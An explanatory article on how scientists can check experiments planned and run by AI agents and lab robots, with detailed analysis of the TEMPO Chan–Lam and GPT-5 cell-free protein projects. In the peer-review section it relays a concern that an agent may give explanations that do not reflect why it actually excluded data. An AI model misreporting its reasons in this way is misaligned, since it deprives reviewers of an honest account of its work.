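# Checking AI-accelerated experiments: can scientists verify results as fast as AI agents produce them?

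## What has to be checked when AI runs an experiment?

Verification means establishing that a reported result is correct. In the experimental sciences, it used to go at about the same pace as the experiments because the same people did both. A chemist who ran a reaction on Monday examined the product on Tuesday. AI systems connected to laboratory robots have sped up experiments much more than verification. According to IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, a Chinese-language news article, a system from Google and the chemistry company Molecule.one planned 384 reactions in half an hour in October 2026, and chemists then had to test the products to learn that two ingredients in nearly every reaction were incompatible. Such a diagnosis can take days because someone has to work out what is in the mixtures and rule out the other ways the plan could have gone wrong.

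Systems that automate research differ in how much they decide. A research agent is a system built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) that uses tools to plan and carry out research steps, with some freedom to choose the next step. It may never handle physical materials. In an automated laboratory, robots carry out and measure experiments from machine-readable instructions. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment based on the last results. That software need not be a language model. *Synergizing Chemical and AI Communities for Advancing Laboratories of the Future* dates the first self-driving laboratories to the late 2010s, when machine-learning models trained on experimental data chose the experiments.

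Most of the chemistry relies on high-throughput experimentation, which means running hundreds or thousands of small reactions in parallel, often at microlitre scale (a microlitre is a millionth of a litre). Each reaction sits in its own well on a plate, and chemists usually want to know its yield, which is the amount of product obtained as a percentage of the most the starting materials could give. If the starting materials could give 200 milligrams and the chemist gets 50, the yield is 25%.

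### From idea to published claim

An experiment goes through the same stages whoever runs it: idea, protocol, execution, measurement, interpretation and published claim. Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that uses copper to bond carbon to nitrogen, can illustrate each stage. In June 2026, OpenAI described a project on a difficult version of this reaction. The nitrogen comes from a primary sulfonamide, a chemical group common in drug-like molecules, and the carbon comes from a boronic acid. Yields are often poor, partly because a side reaction destroys the boronic acid before it can form the bond.

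The idea that TEMPO, a mild oxidant, would help came from GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model. Maria, Molecule.one's chemistry agent, turned the idea into a protocol, which specifies what goes into each well, in what amount and under what conditions. In R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*, Molecule.one's chief executive Piotr Byrski explains that humans made minor corrections to the procedures and gave the final go-ahead. Robots then dispensed the ingredients. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* gives the reaction conditions as 60 °C for 18 hours. Instruments measured the contents of the wells, and software converted the signals into yields and compared them. The resulting claim was that the mean yield had risen from 16.6% to 25.2%.

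A self-driving laboratory also uses its interpretation of one experiment to plan the next, with no publication in between. A measurement error therefore spoils one result and influences which experiments the laboratory runs on the next plate.

An error can enter at any of these stages, and success at one is little evidence of success at the others. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) describes an agent that writes laboratory protocols and corrects its own errors with automated checks. It produced a successful protocol at the first attempt 97% of the time, but the three laboratories in the test were simulations, so the figure leaves out most of what goes wrong with real materials. *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories* (Coley, 2026) lists sticky powders, viscous liquids and sensitive intermediates among the complications. Coley,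 a chemical engineer at MIT, calls the distance between a proposed molecule and a tested one the "execution gap", and he thinks it is the central problem for autonomous laboratories. He adds that a reaction can succeed and still leave an ambiguous result, as happened with the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory.

### Six questions about one reaction

If an agent reports that TEMPO raises the yield of a Chan–Lam coupling, six questions need answers before anyone relies on the result. The times in the table are rules of thumb for an ordinary organic chemistry laboratory, not measured averages.

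| Question | Usual check | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Was the planned experiment the one performed? | Instrument log | Minutes |
| Is the product the substance claimed? | Spectrum | Minutes per sample; half a day or more if the product needs purifying first |
| Is the measured effect real? | Controls and repeats | One to three days |
| Is the explanation right? | Further experiments | Days to months |
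| Is the result new? | Literature search | Hours to days |
| Does another laboratory get it too? | Independent replication | Weeks to months |

None of these questions is about where the idea came from. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) borrows the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between the context of discovery (how someone arrives at an idea) and the context of justification (how others evaluate it). Kekulé claimed to have found the structure of benzene in a dream, and chemists accepted it on other grounds. By the same reasoning, nobody has to understand why a language model came up with TEMPO, but the evidence has to hold up without that explanation.

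Scientists need to check whether the robot did what the protocol asked. If a blocked pipette tip delivers no TEMPO to a well, the low yield will count as evidence against an ingredient that was never added. The instrument log helps, but many logs record the commands a machine received, not the liquid that actually moved. Software can catch some of these failures from the measurements. The agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) flagged failed transfers and poor-quality samples while it analysed a plate that people had designed and prepared. This result comes from one campaign with one reaction system on one instrument, so it shows that the check is possible but not how often it would work elsewhere.

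To find out what is in the well, a high-throughput laboratory normally uses liquid chromatography to separate the mixture, then mass spectrometry to measure the mass of the molecules. At three minutes a sample, 384 wells take about 19 hours of instrument time but little human attention. However, different molecules can have the same mass. If the sulfonamide has a second reactive nitrogen, the copper may attach the new group there, and the product will still have the mass the agent expected. Nuclear magnetic resonance, which gives information on how the atoms connect, can usually distinguish such products. But it works best on a purified sample, and a microlitre reaction may not make enough to purify, so chemists often have to repeat the reaction on a larger scale to identify the product.

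Even if the product is right and the yield looks good, the result may be a false positive, meaning that it passes a test although the claimed effect or substance is not there. Large screens produce false positives by chance alone. If 384 wells all have the same true yield, and random error in each measurement has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the highest reading will be about 15 points too high on average. An agent looking for improvements will pick that well. Repeating the reaction reveals the error. A control, meaning the same reaction without TEMPO on the same plate, shows whether yields are high or low that day for reasons unrelated to TEMPO. An average over many reactions is more reliable than the single best well because random errors mostly cancel, but averaging does not remove errors that shift every well in the same direction. Byrski cautions, for instance, that yields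 at microlitre scale tend to read lower than in larger runs. If that bias is the same with and without TEMPO, the comparison is still valid and only the absolute yields are off.

Repeating an experiment takes at least as long as the reaction itself. An 18-hour reaction takes 18 hours in one well or in 384, so a robot can repeat a whole plate in about the time it needs for a single well. Chemists tend to put more trust in a bench-scale repeat, in which a person runs one of the small automated reactions by hand in ordinary glassware, but a person cannot repeat a whole plate that quickly. *Infrastructure First* (2026) puts the manual limit in many organic synthesis settings at roughly ten reactions a day, including processing and analysis. In *Research Partnerships*, Molecule.one advertises a capacity of 12,000 reactions a week. At those rates, one chemist would need more than four and a half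 years to repeat a single week's output by hand, and twelve working days to repeat even 1% of it. The capacity figure is the company's own, but even if it is several times too high, people can only repeat a selection of the reactions, and a great deal depends on who selects them.

The explanation for a result needs separate evidence. The project's preprint (a paper released before peer review) links the better yields to the suppression of the side reaction that destroys the boronic acid. That is plausible, but TEMPO might instead act mainly on the copper, keeping it in a form that can continue to react. Both explanations predict a higher yield, so to distinguish them a chemist might heat the boronic acid with copper and no sulfonamide, with and without TEMPO, and measure how fast the acid disappears. Experiments like this can take anything from a few days to several months, and for many published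 reactions nobody runs them. Language models make it more tempting to skip these experiments because they can write a fluent mechanism in seconds. Oh and colleagues warn that these models produce plausible but incorrect information and still do worse than specialists on complex chemical problems. Even when the effect is real, a wrong mechanism will mislead someone who later uses it to design another reaction.

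Scientists have to check whether a result is new separately from whether it is true, because a chemist can do everything right and still rediscover a known result. Molecule.one searched CAS SciFinder, a standard database of the chemical literature, and asked four outside chemists for their view. Byrski said that the use of TEMPO in Chan–Lam coupling had been "underexplored" and that this was its first broad test, which is a narrower claim than that nobody had tried it. The difference matters because a search that finds nothing can't quite prove that a result is new. Relevant work may be in a patent or a thesis, or listed under another name for the same compound.

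Finally, independent replication means that a different group gets the same result with its own materials and instruments. It catches problems the original laboratory can't see, such as a trace metal in its bottle of copper salt that is partly responsible for the result. Every repeat that uses that bottle, including those at bench scale, will agree with the others. The other group has to find the time, buy the reagents and make sense of the written procedure to check someone else's result, so this check is the slowest of the six and the one scientists most often leave undone.

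### Verification before the agents

Scientists were checking machines' findings by hand before language models existed. Ross King and his colleagues built Adam, the "Robot Scientist", to study gene function in baker's yeast. Adam formed hypotheses, chose experiments to test them, ran them with laboratory robotics and interpreted the results. *Infrastructure First* cites reports that it could start up to 1,000 experiments in a day. In 2009 the group presented Adam as the first machine to have discovered new scientific knowledge on its own, and supported that claim by confirming its conclusions with manual experiments. Checking by hand was feasible because Adam studied one kind of question in one organism and produced only a small number of conclusions.

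Language-model agents began to be used in laboratories in 2023. The best known was Coscientist, from a team under Gabe Gomes at Carnegie Mellon University. Stoughton reports in *Meet 'Coscientist,' your AI lab partner*, written for the US National Science Foundation, that it learned about a Nobel Prize-winning type of reaction and designed a working procedure on its first try, in a few minutes. Chemists had known these cross-coupling reactions for decades, so the team knew what the right product was, and the questions about explanation and novelty did not come up. When an agent proposes a reaction of its own, all six questions apply, and there is no known answer to compare against.

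The system for checking scientific results already had problems before AI agents began running experiments. Mo cites a 2015 project in which the Open Science Collaboration repeated published psychology studies and got a statistically significant result in only 36% of cases. That percentage can't be carried over to chemistry, but Mo also cites a *Nature* survey of 1,500 scientists in which more than 70% said they had failed to reproduce someone else's experiment. The survey is weaker evidence, since a failed attempt may be the fault of the person repeating the work, but it suggests that the difficulty extends beyond psychology.

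Peer review was never meant to fill this gap. Mo points out that *Nature* made outside refereeing mandatory only in 1973, and referees judge the manuscript but almost never repeat the experiment. *Organic Syntheses* is a rare exception, publishing a procedure only after an editor's laboratory has reproduced it. Otherwise, scientists have relied on a colleague being accountable for the work. A referee can ask a chemist why she left one well out of the analysis, and a chemist who keeps giving bad answers loses her reputation. Mo worries that an agent will answer the same question readily, that its answer may not reflect why it actually dropped the well, and that it has no reputation to lose.

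## How much faster have experiments become, and which steps are still slow?

Claims that AI has made experiments faster usually rest on one of three measures. Throughput is the number of experiments a laboratory runs in a week. Turnaround is the number of days from an idea to a result. The third measure is the money or working time spent per confirmed finding, including checks and failed attempts. A laboratory can improve one of these without improving the others. A second robot may double throughput, but each reaction still takes as long as before, and the number of confirmed findings stays the same if nobody has time to check the extra results.

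The largest numbers are for throughput. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week. Its robots treat cells on plates with 1,536 wells and photograph them through microscopes. If each well counts as one experiment, that is about 1,430 plates a week. Biologists learn very little from a single well, so Recursion analyses the images together to look for possible drug targets. Each target then needs its own experiments.

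Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company, builds laboratory robots on wheeled carts that can operate more than 100 pieces of equipment. Its chief executive, Jason Kelly, prefers to talk about turnaround time, and says a scientist can start an experiment in the evening and have data the next morning. The magazine also reports that the A-Lab in Berkeley works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but it doesn't specify the task or the researcher used for comparison, so the figure is hard to interpret.

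Figures for the third measure are rare, and the ones in the article come from companies. Roche said that AI had helped it develop a cancer drug candidate 25% faster than conventional methods. Lila Sciences, a start-up, claims to have produced and optimised an experimental cell therapy at about 1% of the cost of the leading effort, but nobody has independently confirmed this. Neither figure covers showing that a treatment works in patients, which matters most for a drug.

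### The acceleration factor

Researchers who build self-driving laboratories have a more careful measure, the acceleration factor. It compares how many experiments two methods need to reach the same result:

acceleration factor = experiments the reference method needs ÷ experiments the system needs

Suppose a chemist who picks conditions at random needs 120 reactions to reach a 90% yield, and the software needs 20. The acceleration factor is then 6.

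That is also the median in the literature. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, found 111 papers on self-driving laboratories, of which only 40% directly tried to benchmark performance. The acceleration factors they collected run from 1.3 to 100. Only seven of the 33 values in their table come from two separate sets of physical experiments. For the rest, researchers replayed the search on existing data or ran it in a computer model. The factor of 100, for instance, comes from a simulated search for ways to make palladium films, in which 100 chosen experiments did as well as 10,000 random ones.

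The reference method matters just as much. In 19 of the 33 cases it was random sampling, which no competent chemist would use. Only two cases involve a person, and both have a factor of 1.3. In one, experts looking for the best synthesis temperature needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed ten. They were searching over a single variable, where intuition works well. The other case, on battery electrolytes, shows that random sampling is not always a weak baseline, since it outperformed the person by a factor of 1.3. The algorithm outperformed random sampling by a factor of 6.

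A larger comparison with people is more informative, though it produced no acceleration factor. Fifty expert chemists and an optimisation program each tried to improve the yield of the same reaction, using data from experiments already done. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments. By the fifteenth, the program was ahead on average, and within 50 it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. The reaction had ten variables, and the result is consistent with the survey by Adesiji and colleagues, in which acceleration factors tend to rise with the number of variables.

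The factor also depends on which result the researchers set as the target. One campaign to design tougher mechanical structures appears in the table twice, at 18 and at 56, because the survey reports factors for two targets. Since the target is usually the best value observed so far, a lucky measurement can end the count too early. In the survey's simulations, noise had little effect on the eventual size of the advantage over random sampling, but in complicated search spaces it sharply increased the number of experiments needed to reach that advantage.

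Most importantly, the acceleration factor measures the reduction in experiments, not in time. All 120 random reactions in the example above fit on one 384-well plate and finish in one 18-hour run. If the software picks its 20 reactions in four rounds of five, it takes four times as long with a sixth of the reactions, because each round depends on the last one's results and needs its own run. A high acceleration factor is most useful where experiments are expensive or can't be run in parallel.

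### Three cases and their baselines

The best-documented case with a language model is a project by OpenAI and Ginkgo on cell-free protein synthesis, a way to make proteins without living cells. The ingredients are lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria), DNA that encodes the protein, and a mixture of salts, buffers and energy sources. GPT-5 designed mixtures for 384-well plates. Software rejected designs that Ginkgo's robots could not carry out, and the robots ran the rest. The protein glows green, so a plate reader could measure how much each well contained. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round.

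OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that six rounds of experiments tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates and reduced cost by 40%. The preprint by Smith, Wong and colleagues, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, attributes 29,527 mixtures and 480 plates to the six rounds, and the larger totals to the full six months of work. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* says the 36,000 tests took two months, but that was the time for the last three rounds only. Dividing 36,000 by two months therefore gives a throughput three times too high.

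OpenAI and Ginkgo measured the saving themselves, against a recipe from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford. They calculated from the laboratory's published figures that this recipe cost $698 per gram of protein, while their own best mixture cost $422. These production costs don't show whether GPT-5 worked faster than scientists would have. Testing that would have required a human team to work on the same problem. Smith and colleagues write only that they believe the scale and speed would have been impossible without the system.

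It is also hard to say how much of the 40% is due to GPT-5. By the preprint's figures, the new mixture costs about 23% less per litre than the benchmark and makes 27% more protein, which together give the 40%. Lysate and DNA account for more than 90% of the benchmark's cost. Ginkgo's protocol used a fixed amount of each in every reaction, and less than the benchmark did (25% lysate by volume instead of 30%, and a little over half as much DNA). So most of the saving per litre comes from quantities that GPT-5 did not choose. GPT-5 did find ingredients that raised the protein yield with less lysate and DNA, but halfway through the project Ginkgo's scientists had also switched to a different DNA design and improved the lysate. Running both recipes side by side with the same lysate would show how much the recipe contributes.

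The headline figure also depends on manual work. The cheapest mixture made 0.29 grams of protein per litre in the small wells where the robots screened it. It made 3.04 grams per litre when people tested it by hand in 2-millilitre tubes, which let in more oxygen. The team also tried another of its best mixtures on twelve other proteins, and six of them showed up on a standard gel. Jewett, who held the previous record, called the project "a pretty big deal", but his comment doesn't count as a replication.

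At AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, language-model agents plan experiments on DNA and write the code that drives the instruments. In its longest demonstration, the system encoded data as DNA, made the strands, stored them, sequenced them and decoded the result. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, report that this took 162.9 hours, just under seven days, with 25 instruments and 9,365 machine steps, and that people only replenished the reagents. Describing the version that *Nature* published on 4 November 2026, Wataru Nakamura of WirelessWire News gives 11,382 operations and says that people also maintained the machines. The result was easy to check because the team knew what data it had encoded and only had to compare the decoded data with the original.

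The speed-up that Wu and colleagues report comes from another experiment, in which the agents merged similar procedures they had to test and ran them at the same time. This took 399 minutes instead of 1,435, a factor of 3.6. Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) gives 3.2 for the concurrent runs in the *Nature* paper. In the preprint, the baseline is AutoDNA doing one job after another. A technician would also process similar samples together, so the factor doesn't show that AutoDNA is faster than people. The team did compare the quality of AutoDNA's work with that of people. Its nucleic acid test agreed with a manual one on which samples were positive, and its DNA synthesis yields were comparable to those that specialists had reported.

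Claims of speedup in computational chemistry are bolder but rest on a vaguer baseline. Extance writes in *AI agents accelerate catalyst discovery from simulation to scale-up* that new agents can complete in minutes what once took computational chemists days. That claim covers a whole field, so it has no single baseline. An expert with a ready-made script might need ten minutes for a calculation that takes a newcomer a week.

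El Agente Q is a well-known example of these agents. A user describes a problem in ordinary language, and the system divides it into smaller tasks, runs the simulations and changes its approach if the software reports an error. *El Agente Quntur* (2026) rates El Agente Q at the level of a university student on a restricted set of tasks, such as finding a molecule's most stable shape or calculating its vibrations. The paper introduces a successor meant to cover far more of quantum chemistry, and lists related agents for solid materials and for simulations of quantum computers.

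Agents like El Agente Q mostly save the time people spend preparing files, choosing settings and restarting failed runs. The calculation itself takes as long as before unless the agent uses a faster method. ChemGraph, another agent described in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), does this with neural networks trained to approximate the slow calculations. This can save much more time, but the approximation may fail on molecules unlike those in its training data, so whoever checks the result has to consider that too. With either method the output is a prediction, so if a chemist gets a list of promising catalysts in minutes instead of days, somebody still has to make and test them at the old speed.

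### What does not get shorter

Some steps take as long as the chemistry or biology requires. Cell lines need time to grow and reactions need time to finish, as Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) points out. The paper treats mathematics and computer science as the main exceptions, because a computer can do much of the checking there. AutoDNA's agents reached such a limit when they tried to shorten a DNA synthesis reaction after raising its yield above 98%. The yield fell, and they stopped.

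Purification is slow because different mixtures often need different treatment to isolate the product, even when a robot can heat 384 of them together. High-throughput laboratories avoid this step by measuring the crude mixture. The OpenAI project also benefited from using a protein that glows. Most proteins don't glow, so the team needed a gel and a chemical tag to look for the other twelve proteins.

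Queues can get longer as other steps speed up. For example, reactions that run side by side may have to pass through a measuring instrument one at a time. Google DeepMind notes that many scientists already struggle to get enough time in experimental facilities and expects agents to make this worse by producing more ideas to test. Waiting also changed the experiments at Ginkgo, where reactions meant to incubate for 20 hours sometimes incubated for up to 30 because the laboratory was busy. From the fourth round on, the team gave GPT-5 the actual times so that it could account for them.

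Finding out why an experiment failed is the step whose length is hardest to predict. In the first OpenAI–Ginkgo round, the standard deviation among repeats of the same mixture on the same plate was sometimes more than 40% of the mean. GPT-5 noted the problem in its laboratory notebook, but Ginkgo's staff had to find the cause by testing the stock solutions by hand. They diluted some so that the robot could dispense them accurately and changed others that tended to form solids. The typical variation then fell to 17%.

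Failures that stop the machines are easier to notice than those that don't. At the A-Lab, a jammed rack or a spilled sample halts the robots and alerts a graduate student, who can check the cameras remotely. No alert goes out if a sensor drifts or two samples are swapped. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026), a preprint, lists such silent failures, along with contamination, among the obstacles that set biological experiments apart from software. GPT-5 once made a unit-conversion error that left every well on a plate with only glucose and ribose. The wells made no protein, so the error was obvious. If the same mistake had halved one ingredient, the plate would have looked like an ordinary disappointing result. Smith and colleagues count two badly flawed designs among 480 plates, but that count leaves out any they didn't notice.

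Independent replication does not have to grow with throughput, because another laboratory can test a claim without repeating the search that led to it. To test the $422 recipe, a group would need to make one mixture a few times, not 36,000. It would still have to prepare its own lysate, which at Ginkgo involves growing bacteria overnight, fermenting them, breaking them open and clearing the liquid twice in a centrifuge. The robots in Boston don't speed up this preparation in other laboratories. The amount of replication work does grow if the number of claims rises too.

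### A 100-day project

The slow steps limit how much faster a whole project can get. Suppose a project takes 100 days: 60 for planning and analysis, 30 for bench work and 10 for checks. If agents make the planning and analysis 20 times faster, those 60 days become three and the other 40 don't change. The whole project then takes 43 days, about 2.3 times faster than before.

This is Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. With *p* = 0.6 and *s* = 20, this gives 2.3. Even if an agent planned and analysed everything instantly, the project would still take 40 days, which is 2.5 times faster than before. To improve on that, the laboratory has to speed up the bench work too. The last row of the table assumes that robots make it five times faster.

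| | Planning and analysis | Bench work | Checks | Total | Share of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 days | 30 days | 10 days | 100 days | 10% |
| Planning and analysis 20 times faster | 3 days | 30 days | 10 days | 43 days | 23% |
| Bench work also 5 times faster | 3 days | 6 days | 10 days | 19 days | 53% |

The calculation assumes that the steps happen one after another, which may be too pessimistic, since a team can check one result while the robots work on the next. It also assumes that each project needs the same amount of checking as before, which is probably too optimistic if agents draw more conclusions from each project than people did.

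The people who do the checks will notice the change most. A team that runs projects back to back used to need 10 days of checking in every 100. It needs 23 in the second row of the table and 53 in the third. The temptation to skip the checks grows at the same rate, because skipping them would have saved a tenth of the time in the original project and would save more than half in the fastest version.

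## What did chemists check in two projects run largely by AI?

In 2026, Molecule.one took part in two projects in which an AI system did most of the planning and chemists checked the results. The first, with OpenAI, ran from 4 March to 4 June and led to the claim that TEMPO improves a difficult Chan–Lam coupling. The second, with Google, ran from 2 October to 1 November and led to a reaction that removes a nitrogen atom from a molecule. Most of what is public about the projects comes from the companies' own posts, preprints and interviews. The TEMPO preprint, for example, lists only authors who work for Molecule.one or OpenAI.

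Both projects used Maria, Molecule.one's chemistry agent, and the company's robots. Chemists still did experiments by hand in both projects before the companies announced a result, although Molecule.one's *Autonomous chemistry AI research with Maria™* says that analyzing the results requires no human analytical chemists. That claim may be true of routine measurements.

### How TEMPO got onto the list

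In Chan–Lam coupling, copper takes up the sulfonamide and the carbon group of the boronic acid, joins them and releases the product. The copper ends this cycle with an extra electron, and it can't start again until an oxidant removes that electron. Chemists usually use oxygen from the air as the oxidant. In the project's preprint, *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings*, Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues trace part of the trouble to this step. Oxygen can form peroxides along the way, and these convert the boronic acid into a phenol. The phenol then uses up more boronic acid in a side reaction.

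Primary sulfonamides are especially difficult because their nitrogen reacts weakly, which gives the boronic acid more time to break down. The nitrogen also has two hydrogen atoms, and carbon groups sometimes replace both when the chemist wants to replace only one. Strambeanu, Leonard, Doyle and colleagues (2025) found that the results depend heavily on the starting materials. The OpenAI project took its baseline conditions from their 3,904 reactions.

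TEMPO is a stable radical, a molecule that has an unpaired electron but can still be stored. It can exchange electrons with copper, and chemists often use the two together to oxidise alcohols. TEMPO was a reasonable oxidant to try in Chan–Lam coupling, but so were several others.

Chemists working with Maria gave GPT-5.4 prompts that all asked whether a given strategy could improve a given class of reaction. The model generated thousands of proposals and ranked them by criteria such as novelty and tractability. The chemists reviewed the small group at the top and chose four for the laboratory. This saved them a lot of reading, but it meant they didn't check whether the model had ranked a better idea lower.

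OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal* gives an edited summary of how GPT-5.4 reached the TEMPO proposal, not the original log. The model began with greener solvents for ordinary amines. It set sulfonamides aside because they would make the products harder to identify, but returned to them after finding few examples in the literature. The chemists then told it to keep the same starting materials and explore other reaction conditions. It considered different copper salts, bases and oxidants, among other things, but the plan at the end of that phase did not include TEMPO. TEMPO entered the final plan only after the chemists asked the model to polish the details.

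Even then, GPT-5.4 called TEMPO "an uncertain mechanistic probe, not an assumed promoter" and rated two other mild oxidants, NMO and benzoquinone, as more promising. In the laboratory, NMO made little difference and benzoquinone lowered the yield considerably, while TEMPO raised it. Jastrzębski, who led the project at Molecule.one, calls this "engineered serendipity" in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*. He thinks the model would probably have dropped TEMPO if it had been able to run fewer experiments. GPT-5.4 therefore deserves credit for putting TEMPO on the list, but it took the screen to show that TEMPO worked.

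The summary also describes mistakes that GPT-5.4 caught in its own plans. One design was meant to reverse the proportions of the two starting materials but changed the amount of only one, and the model corrected it. It also set aside a paper with a relevant-looking title because the abstract didn't support the point. Checks like these need no laboratory, and catching such mistakes early avoids wasting a plate of reactions.

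### From the plan to the plates

The robots ran a quite different experiment from GPT-5.4's final plan, which was to test 500 pairs of starting materials under ten sets of conditions, all in a mixture of water and dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO), a common solvent. The robots instead tested 96 pairs, combining 12 sulfonamides with 8 boronic acids, under 53 sets of conditions and later another 52. None of the solvent mixtures they used contained DMSO.

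OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes several slight corrections by people, the largest of which was removing the solvent DMSO. The chemists worried that DMSO would react with the stronger oxidants in the comparison. Those oxidants might then have done badly only because the solvent had used them up, making TEMPO look better than it was. GPT-5.4 had dropped hydrogen peroxide from its plan, partly because it reacts with DMSO, but had kept the solvent. The chemists removed the solvent, and the robots tested hydrogen peroxide after all.

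Another change left the original hypothesis untested. GPT-5.4 had proposed testing whether oxidants help when copper is scarce, at one copper atom or fewer per 100 sulfonamide molecules. The first round used 10 to 40 copper atoms per 100 molecules, and the second never went below 2.5. The project still found something useful. OpenAI explains that Maria turned the proposal into experimental grids and people corrected them, but it doesn't say who changed the amount of copper. A reader would have to ask the team why the experiment took this form.

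GPT-5.4 analysed the results of the first round and proposed the second, which varied the amounts of TEMPO and copper. The two rounds came to 10,080 reactions. OpenAI says that this is more than a chemist doing three reactions every day would run in a decade. That is true only if the chemist takes weekends and holidays off. At three a day, the reactions would take 3,360 days, which is just over nine years without a day off, or more than 13 years at 250 working days a year.

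At its advertised capacity, Maria could handle all of them in less than a week. A single instrument would need 21 days to measure them at three minutes a sample. Even so, much of the three months must have gone into planning, preparation and checks.

The main results are averages over the 96 pairs:

| Round | TEMPO per sulfonamide molecule | Copper per 100 sulfonamide molecules | Mean estimated yield | Reactions above 30% yield |
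|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 10 | 12.2% | 9.9% |
| First | 1 | 10 | 19.6% | 26.6% |
| Second | None | 20 | 16.6% | 15.6% |
| Second | 2 | 20 | 25.2% | 37.5% |

In the first round, the two reactions in the table also used different bases and solvents. According to the supporting information for *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings*, the team compared the best conditions it had found for each oxidant at that copper level. The robots had also run a control with the same base and solvent as the TEMPO reaction. Since the team chose the best control, this one presumably did no better, so the choice shouldn't have made TEMPO look better than it was.

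OpenAI also reports that yields improved for 88% of the boronic acids (seven of eight) and 83% of the sulfonamides (ten of twelve). The number of reactions is large because the robots tested these few starting materials under many conditions. The results are good evidence about which conditions work for those materials, but much weaker evidence about materials the robots never tried.

The design also repeated no reaction within a round, since 96 pairs under 53 conditions come to exactly the 5,088 reactions the robots ran. A yield for one pair is therefore a single reading that could easily be off, but other results support the average. Yields generally rose as the robots added more TEMPO. A cheaper relative, 4-hydroxy-TEMPO, worked about as well, while a similarly shaped molecule that isn't a radical did clearly worse. Random error would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

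The reason TEMPO helps is less certain. In the second round, the estimated yield of side products from boronic acid breakdown fell from 37.3% to 30.2% when the robots added two TEMPO molecules per sulfonamide. This fits the idea that TEMPO protects the boronic acid, but a faster coupling would also leave less of it to break down. Rzymkowski and colleagues say the explanation needs further study.

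### Why microlitre yields can mislead

Each reaction had a volume of 28.6 microlitres, roughly half a drop of water. Even a perfect yield would have given only about a tenth of a milligram of product. The robot added the sulfonamide as 2 microlitres of solution, so an error of just 0.2 microlitres would change the amount added by 10%.

Reactions in tiny wells can also behave differently from reactions in flasks. The starting materials didn't dissolve well enough in the wells to reach the concentration a chemist would normally use, and dilute reactions are often slower. The robots also sealed the plates with foil, so the reactions without an added oxidant depended on the oxygen trapped in the wells. If too little of that oxygen reached the copper, these controls would have done worse than in an open flask, and TEMPO would have seemed more helpful than it is.

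The yields are also estimates. The instrument measured how much light each product absorbed and compared it with the absorption of a known amount of caffeine. Products differ in how much light they absorb, so software predicted each one's absorption and corrected for it. The supporting information omits the details of this prediction and of the yield calculation as confidential, though the team may share them privately. Byrski told R&D World that there was no plan to release the raw reaction data either, so outside chemists can repeat the reactions but can't recalculate the 25.2%.

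This affects the comparison less than the yields themselves. Suppose the true yields of one product are 12% without TEMPO and 24% with it, and the software overestimates both by half, giving 18% and 36%. TEMPO still doubles the yield, but the second reaction is wrongly counted among those above 30%. The team also remeasured the best TEMPO reactions and their controls with a slower method that separates the mixture better, and found no significant difference in the conclusions.

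### Fourteen repeats by hand

Human chemists then repeated the reaction for 14 pairs of starting materials, with and without TEMPO. These 28 reactions were about 0.3% of the number the robots had run. Each used roughly 560 times as much material as a robot-run reaction, at three times the concentration. The chemists put a needle through the cap of each vial to let in air, so the controls were no longer limited to the oxygen sealed inside.

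The chemists chose the first four pairs from those that had given relatively high yields with TEMPO in the screen. To get the best yield from the control, they used the amount of copper that had worked best without an oxidant, four times as much as in the TEMPO reactions. With TEMPO, the yield rose from 10% to 33% in one pair, from 27% to 59% in another and from 36% to 99% in a third, but fell from 49% to 42% in the fourth. The chemists purified the products and used nuclear magnetic resonance to confirm that all four were the intended substances.

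The other ten pairs were a better test of whether the effect extends to new materials, because nine of the ten boronic acids had not been in the screen. TEMPO increased the amount of product in eight pairs and more than doubled it in five. In one pair the amount rose about eighteenfold, and in another it fell to about a quarter. For these pairs, Rzymkowski and colleagues report only the amount of product relative to a standard, measured by chromatography on the unpurified mixture.

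That measure is fairly rough. For one of the first four pairs, chromatography showed a 3.2-fold increase, while yields measured by nuclear magnetic resonance showed a 2.2-fold increase. Some of the difference may come from product lost during purification. OpenAI's statement that TEMPO more than doubled the result in eight of the 14 pairs is based on the chromatography results.

In total, 11 of the 14 pairs improved, or 79%. If TEMPO made no difference and each pair were equally likely to go up or down, the chance of 11 or more improvements would be about 3%. So chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The more difficult question is how often TEMPO would help with other starting materials. If the 14 pairs were a random sample of *n* pairs with an observed share *p* of improvements, the Wilson method would give this 95% confidence interval:

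(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 11/14, *n* = 14 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from about 52% to 92%, so TEMPO might help with just over half of all such pairs or with more than nine in ten. An exact calculation gives a slightly wider range, from 49% to 95%.

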